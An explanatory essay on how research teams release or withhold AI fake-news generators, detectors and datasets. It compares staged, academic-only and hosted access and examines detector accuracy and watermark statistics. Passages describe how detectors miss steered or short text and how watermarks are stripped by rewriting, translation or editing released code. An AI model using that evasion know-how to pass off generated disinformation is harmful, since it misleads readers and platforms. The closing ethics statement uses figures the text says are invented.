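*Fact-Enhanced Synthetic News Generation* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes FACTGEN, a system designed to write detailed articles that stay close to a given claim. It searches a collection of news sentences for facts related to the claim, and GPT-2 writes an article from the claim and those facts. During training, another component tries to recover hidden words of the claim from the article, which helps keep the article on topic. Two annotators rated the trustworthiness of FACTGEN's articles at 2.18 out of 3, compared with 1.97 for Grover's, although they agreed with each other only weakly. The added facts do not make an article true. For example, one sample about a nuclear agreement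 with Iran includes a billionaire who used to be governor of Iraq.

Shu and colleagues also made a detector from FACTGEN, which was right 82 per cent of the time on an equal mix of its articles and real ones. They proposed to publish the code for both the generator and the detector but to share the trained parameters only for academic use. Leite and colleagues similarly share AI-TRAITS, their collection of tailored false stories, on request.

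FACTGEN's policy of sharing its trained models only with academic users excludes the people its makers hoped to help. They suggest that journalists could use the generator to draft articles, but a newspaper would have to train the models itself, as would a social media company that wanted to run the detector. A forger could also train them, because the code and the starting version of GPT-2 are public.

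Moorjani and colleagues made their code and data public but withheld their trained style-infusion model, even from academics. Other researchers therefore cannot check whether the original model behaves as the paper describes. The team can still release the model later if the danger turns out to be small.

### Publishing detectors and data without the generator

Huang and McKeown (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, built a generator to train detectors but did not release the generator. Detectors trained on machine-made fake news had done badly on fake news written by people. Existing generators made almost everything in an article false, whereas more than half of the roughly 40 human-written examples Huang and McKeown examined mixed false claims with accurate information. Their generator therefore took a real article, replaced one important sentence with a false one,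 and sometimes added an invented quotation or an emotive word. Crowd workers checked that the new sentences were false.

The team published its detector code and PropaNews, a collection of 2,256 articles, half of them fake. Training on PropaNews raised one detector's score on human-written articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact from 57.7 to 65.3, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On articles from Snopes, another fact-checking site, the same detector scored only 53.0. Adding more generated articles helped at first, but the gains stopped at about five times the original number.

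This benefit is modest, but it is the one Huang and McKeown named in their ethics statement, and they measured it. The articles alone provided it, so there was no need to release the generator. Releasing only the articles is harder on researchers who work in other languages, because the generator and its articles are in English only. Anyone who wants a Russian version must rebuild the generator from the paper, which a skilled forger could also do.

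### What each option stops

| What the team releases | Whom it stops | Whom it inconveniences | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as with ENGINE and Grover | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Models in stages, as with GPT-2 | People who cannot train their own, until the next stage | Outside researchers, for the same time | Only before each stage |
| Code, with parameters for academics, as with FACTGEN | People who cannot repeat the training | Newspapers and platforms | The team can stop sharing but cannot recall copies |
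| Code and data without the model, as with style infusion | People who lack the equipment | Researchers who want to check the results | The model can still come out later, but the code cannot come back |
| Detectors and sample articles, as with PropaNews | People who cannot rebuild the generator from the paper | Researchers in other languages | The generator can still come out later |
| Use through the team's own server, as with GPT-2's partners | Anyone the team turns away | Researchers who need to change the model | Yes, for future use |

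Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, compare access to a technology to a ratchet, which turns only one way. A team that runs the method on its own server can cut off existing users, but it must pay to keep the server running, and articles those users have already generated remain in circulation.

How much a small release prevents depends on how hard it is to rebuild whatever the team keeps.

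### Why withholding code often achieves little

A competent programmer could probably rebuild a guide-phrase method like K2T in a few days, because the paper gives the whole formula, and the table of word similarities and the language model are public. Publishing the paper but withholding the code therefore delays that person only slightly, and does not hinder people who only want the idea.

Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three hazards in published research. It can provide a finished product that anyone can use for harm, provide data or code that people with some skill can use, or draw attention to an idea that malicious people had not considered. Withholding code addresses only the second hazard. The paper still draws attention to the idea, and a finished product would be more dangerous than the code. They give the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression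 in a video. It had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easily used product, which they thought made harmful use much less likely.

Free open models that follow written instructions, however, are already an easy alternative to guide phrases. Withholding the guide-phrase code would stop only people who can run a research program but not write one, and who need an exact phrase that an instructed model will not reliably include. There cannot be many such people, so releasing the code adds little harm.

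Anyone who tries to restrict a method faces the problem that others can combine public parts. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that two pieces of research can each seem harmless but be dangerous together. For example, someone could combine a steering method with an open model, and neither team could prevent this by withholding its own code.

Withholding a method prevents more misuse when the valuable part is expensive or impossible to rebuild. In early 2019, few people could have trained the largest GPT-2. If a team had recorded how thousands of readers reacted to different false stories, others could not recreate that data from a formula in a paper. Keeping the data private would protect people, but K2T is only a few lines of code, so withholding it would mostly make it harder for others to test.

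### Detection as a condition of release

Several teams have released a generator with the assurance that detectors can recognise its output. That assurance is worth checking, which requires knowing something about how detectors work.

Most detectors are classifiers that learn from many examples which patterns distinguish human-written from machine-written texts. Solaiman and colleagues found that even a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words could recognise 88 per cent of texts from the smallest GPT-2 and 74 per cent from the largest. Other detectors use a language model, without further training, to calculate how probable a text is.

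One pattern that detectors use comes from decoding. To avoid odd words, a program often discards the least likely tokens at each step and picks from those that make up, say, the top 96 per cent of the probability. People do not write this way. If each word a person writes has a 96 per cent chance of falling in that range, the chance that a 500-word article stays within it throughout is

$$0.96^{500} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-9},$$

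or about one in 700 million. A generated article stays within it every time. A detector that knows the generator's probabilities well can see this, which is how Zellers and colleagues explained Grover's success at detecting itself. The pattern is much weaker in a short text, and a detector that estimates the probabilities differently may miss it.

OpenAI's detector needed about 70 English words to reach 90 per cent accuracy. One of OpenAI's simpler detectors fell to 76 per cent after researchers trained GPT-2 further on product reviews. A team that releases a guide-phrase method should therefore test a detector on steered text, because the detector's score on ordinary output is weak evidence of its accuracy on steered text.

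It can be easier to recognise an operation than an article. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover caught only a small percentage of the extremist texts but hardly ever accused a human writer. If a detector catches 2 per cent of a site's generated articles, the chance that it catches at least one in a hundred is

$$1-0.98^{100} \approx 0.87 .$$

A few confident detections can then justify a closer look at the site. This works only if false alarms are extremely rare.

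### Detecting falsehood in 2025 and 2026

Readers usually care more about whether an article is false than about who wrote it. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested whether models could recognise false articles from their text. They cite a 2025 study by some of the same researchers in which people and the best model-based detectors were both only about 60 per cent accurate on fake news that people had made with AI.

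The new test used 6,798 false articles generated from claims that Snopes had checked. The methods for generating them ranged from simple requests for false news to small changes to accurate facts. The table shows the percentage of articles that three models recognised as false. Where the table gives a range, it covers two ways of revising the articles.

| How the article became false | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
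|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded from one false statement | 95 | 88–89 | 29 |
| Written from a simple request | 90–92 | 64–67 | 10–12 |
| Imitated a real article's style | 75–77 | 60–64 | 12–13 |
| True claim in an invented context | 70–78 | 46–56 | 1–2 |
| True claim with mismatched background | 63–66 | 43–47 | 2 |
| Small changes to true facts | 61–66 | 46–52 | 1–2 |

Models have become better at detecting false articles very quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, missed almost every article that mixed truth and falsehood, while Gemini 3 Flash caught most of them. Models released since then probably do better still. But more reasoning did not always help. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason more, its score on articles written from a simple request fell from 71–73 per cent to 64–67 per cent.

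A guide phrase produces a story built around one false statement, similar to the easiest row of the table. But the 95 per cent may not apply to a story about a village footbridge that nobody has written about before. Snopes had already investigated the claims in the test, and the models may have learned about many of them in training. GPT-5.1 did comparatively badly on local and community news, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of regional knowledge.

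The test also could not measure false alarms, because all 6,798 articles were meant to be false. A model that called every article false would have scored 100 per cent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 articles are false, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of the true ones. A newspaper or platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove about 50 true articles and nine false ones. For a detector to be a useful condition of release, its makers would have to report how often it flags real local news as well as how many fakes it catches.

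### Watermarks

A watermark avoids some of these problems by marking a text while the program writes it. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", differently at each step. The program slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, and readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can later count how many tokens are green. In a text of $n$ tokens, ordinary writing should contain about half, so the test calculates

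$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}},$$

where $g$ is the number of green tokens. With 140 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is about 5.7, which would happen by chance roughly once in 100 million texts. False alarms are therefore much rarer than with an ordinary detector.

Watermarks work badly on short texts. If 70 per cent of the tokens in a 30-token post are green, $z$ is only about 2.2, a score that more than one in a hundred unmarked posts would reach by chance. Names and fixed expressions also leave the program little choice of token. Someone can remove much of the mark by having another model rewrite or translate the article. Like the European label, a watermark does not show whether a text is true.

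A team that releases its code also loses control of the watermark, since users can delete the line that adds it. A licence requiring the watermark would bind only honest users, since forgers could ignore it. Users cannot edit code that runs on the team's own server, so a watermark requirement is much more effective for hosted access than for downloads.

### A model ethics statement

An ethics statement for a guide-phrase news generator can cover these points in about 150 words. In the example below, the team, the tests and all the figures are invented. The team tests its code with outsiders before releasing it, because it can't undo the release afterwards.

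The most likely misuser is a small operation that wants false local news, and it can already get similar articles from a free chat model. This method adds exact control over one phrase, and it cannot refuse a request. The evidence of benefit is modest. Twelve teachers used the method to write invented reports for lessons on checking news, in half the usual time. Nobody has tested it in a newsroom, and 61 per cent of 200 test articles contained an invented name or figure, so it is unsuitable for unchecked reporting. The team is publishing the paper and 5,000 labelled samples today. Two fact-checking groups will test the code for 90 days before its release, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Withholding the code permanently would delay a programmer by only days and prevent others from checking these results. The team will still withhold it if the testers find that readers believe its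 false reports more often than a chat model's.
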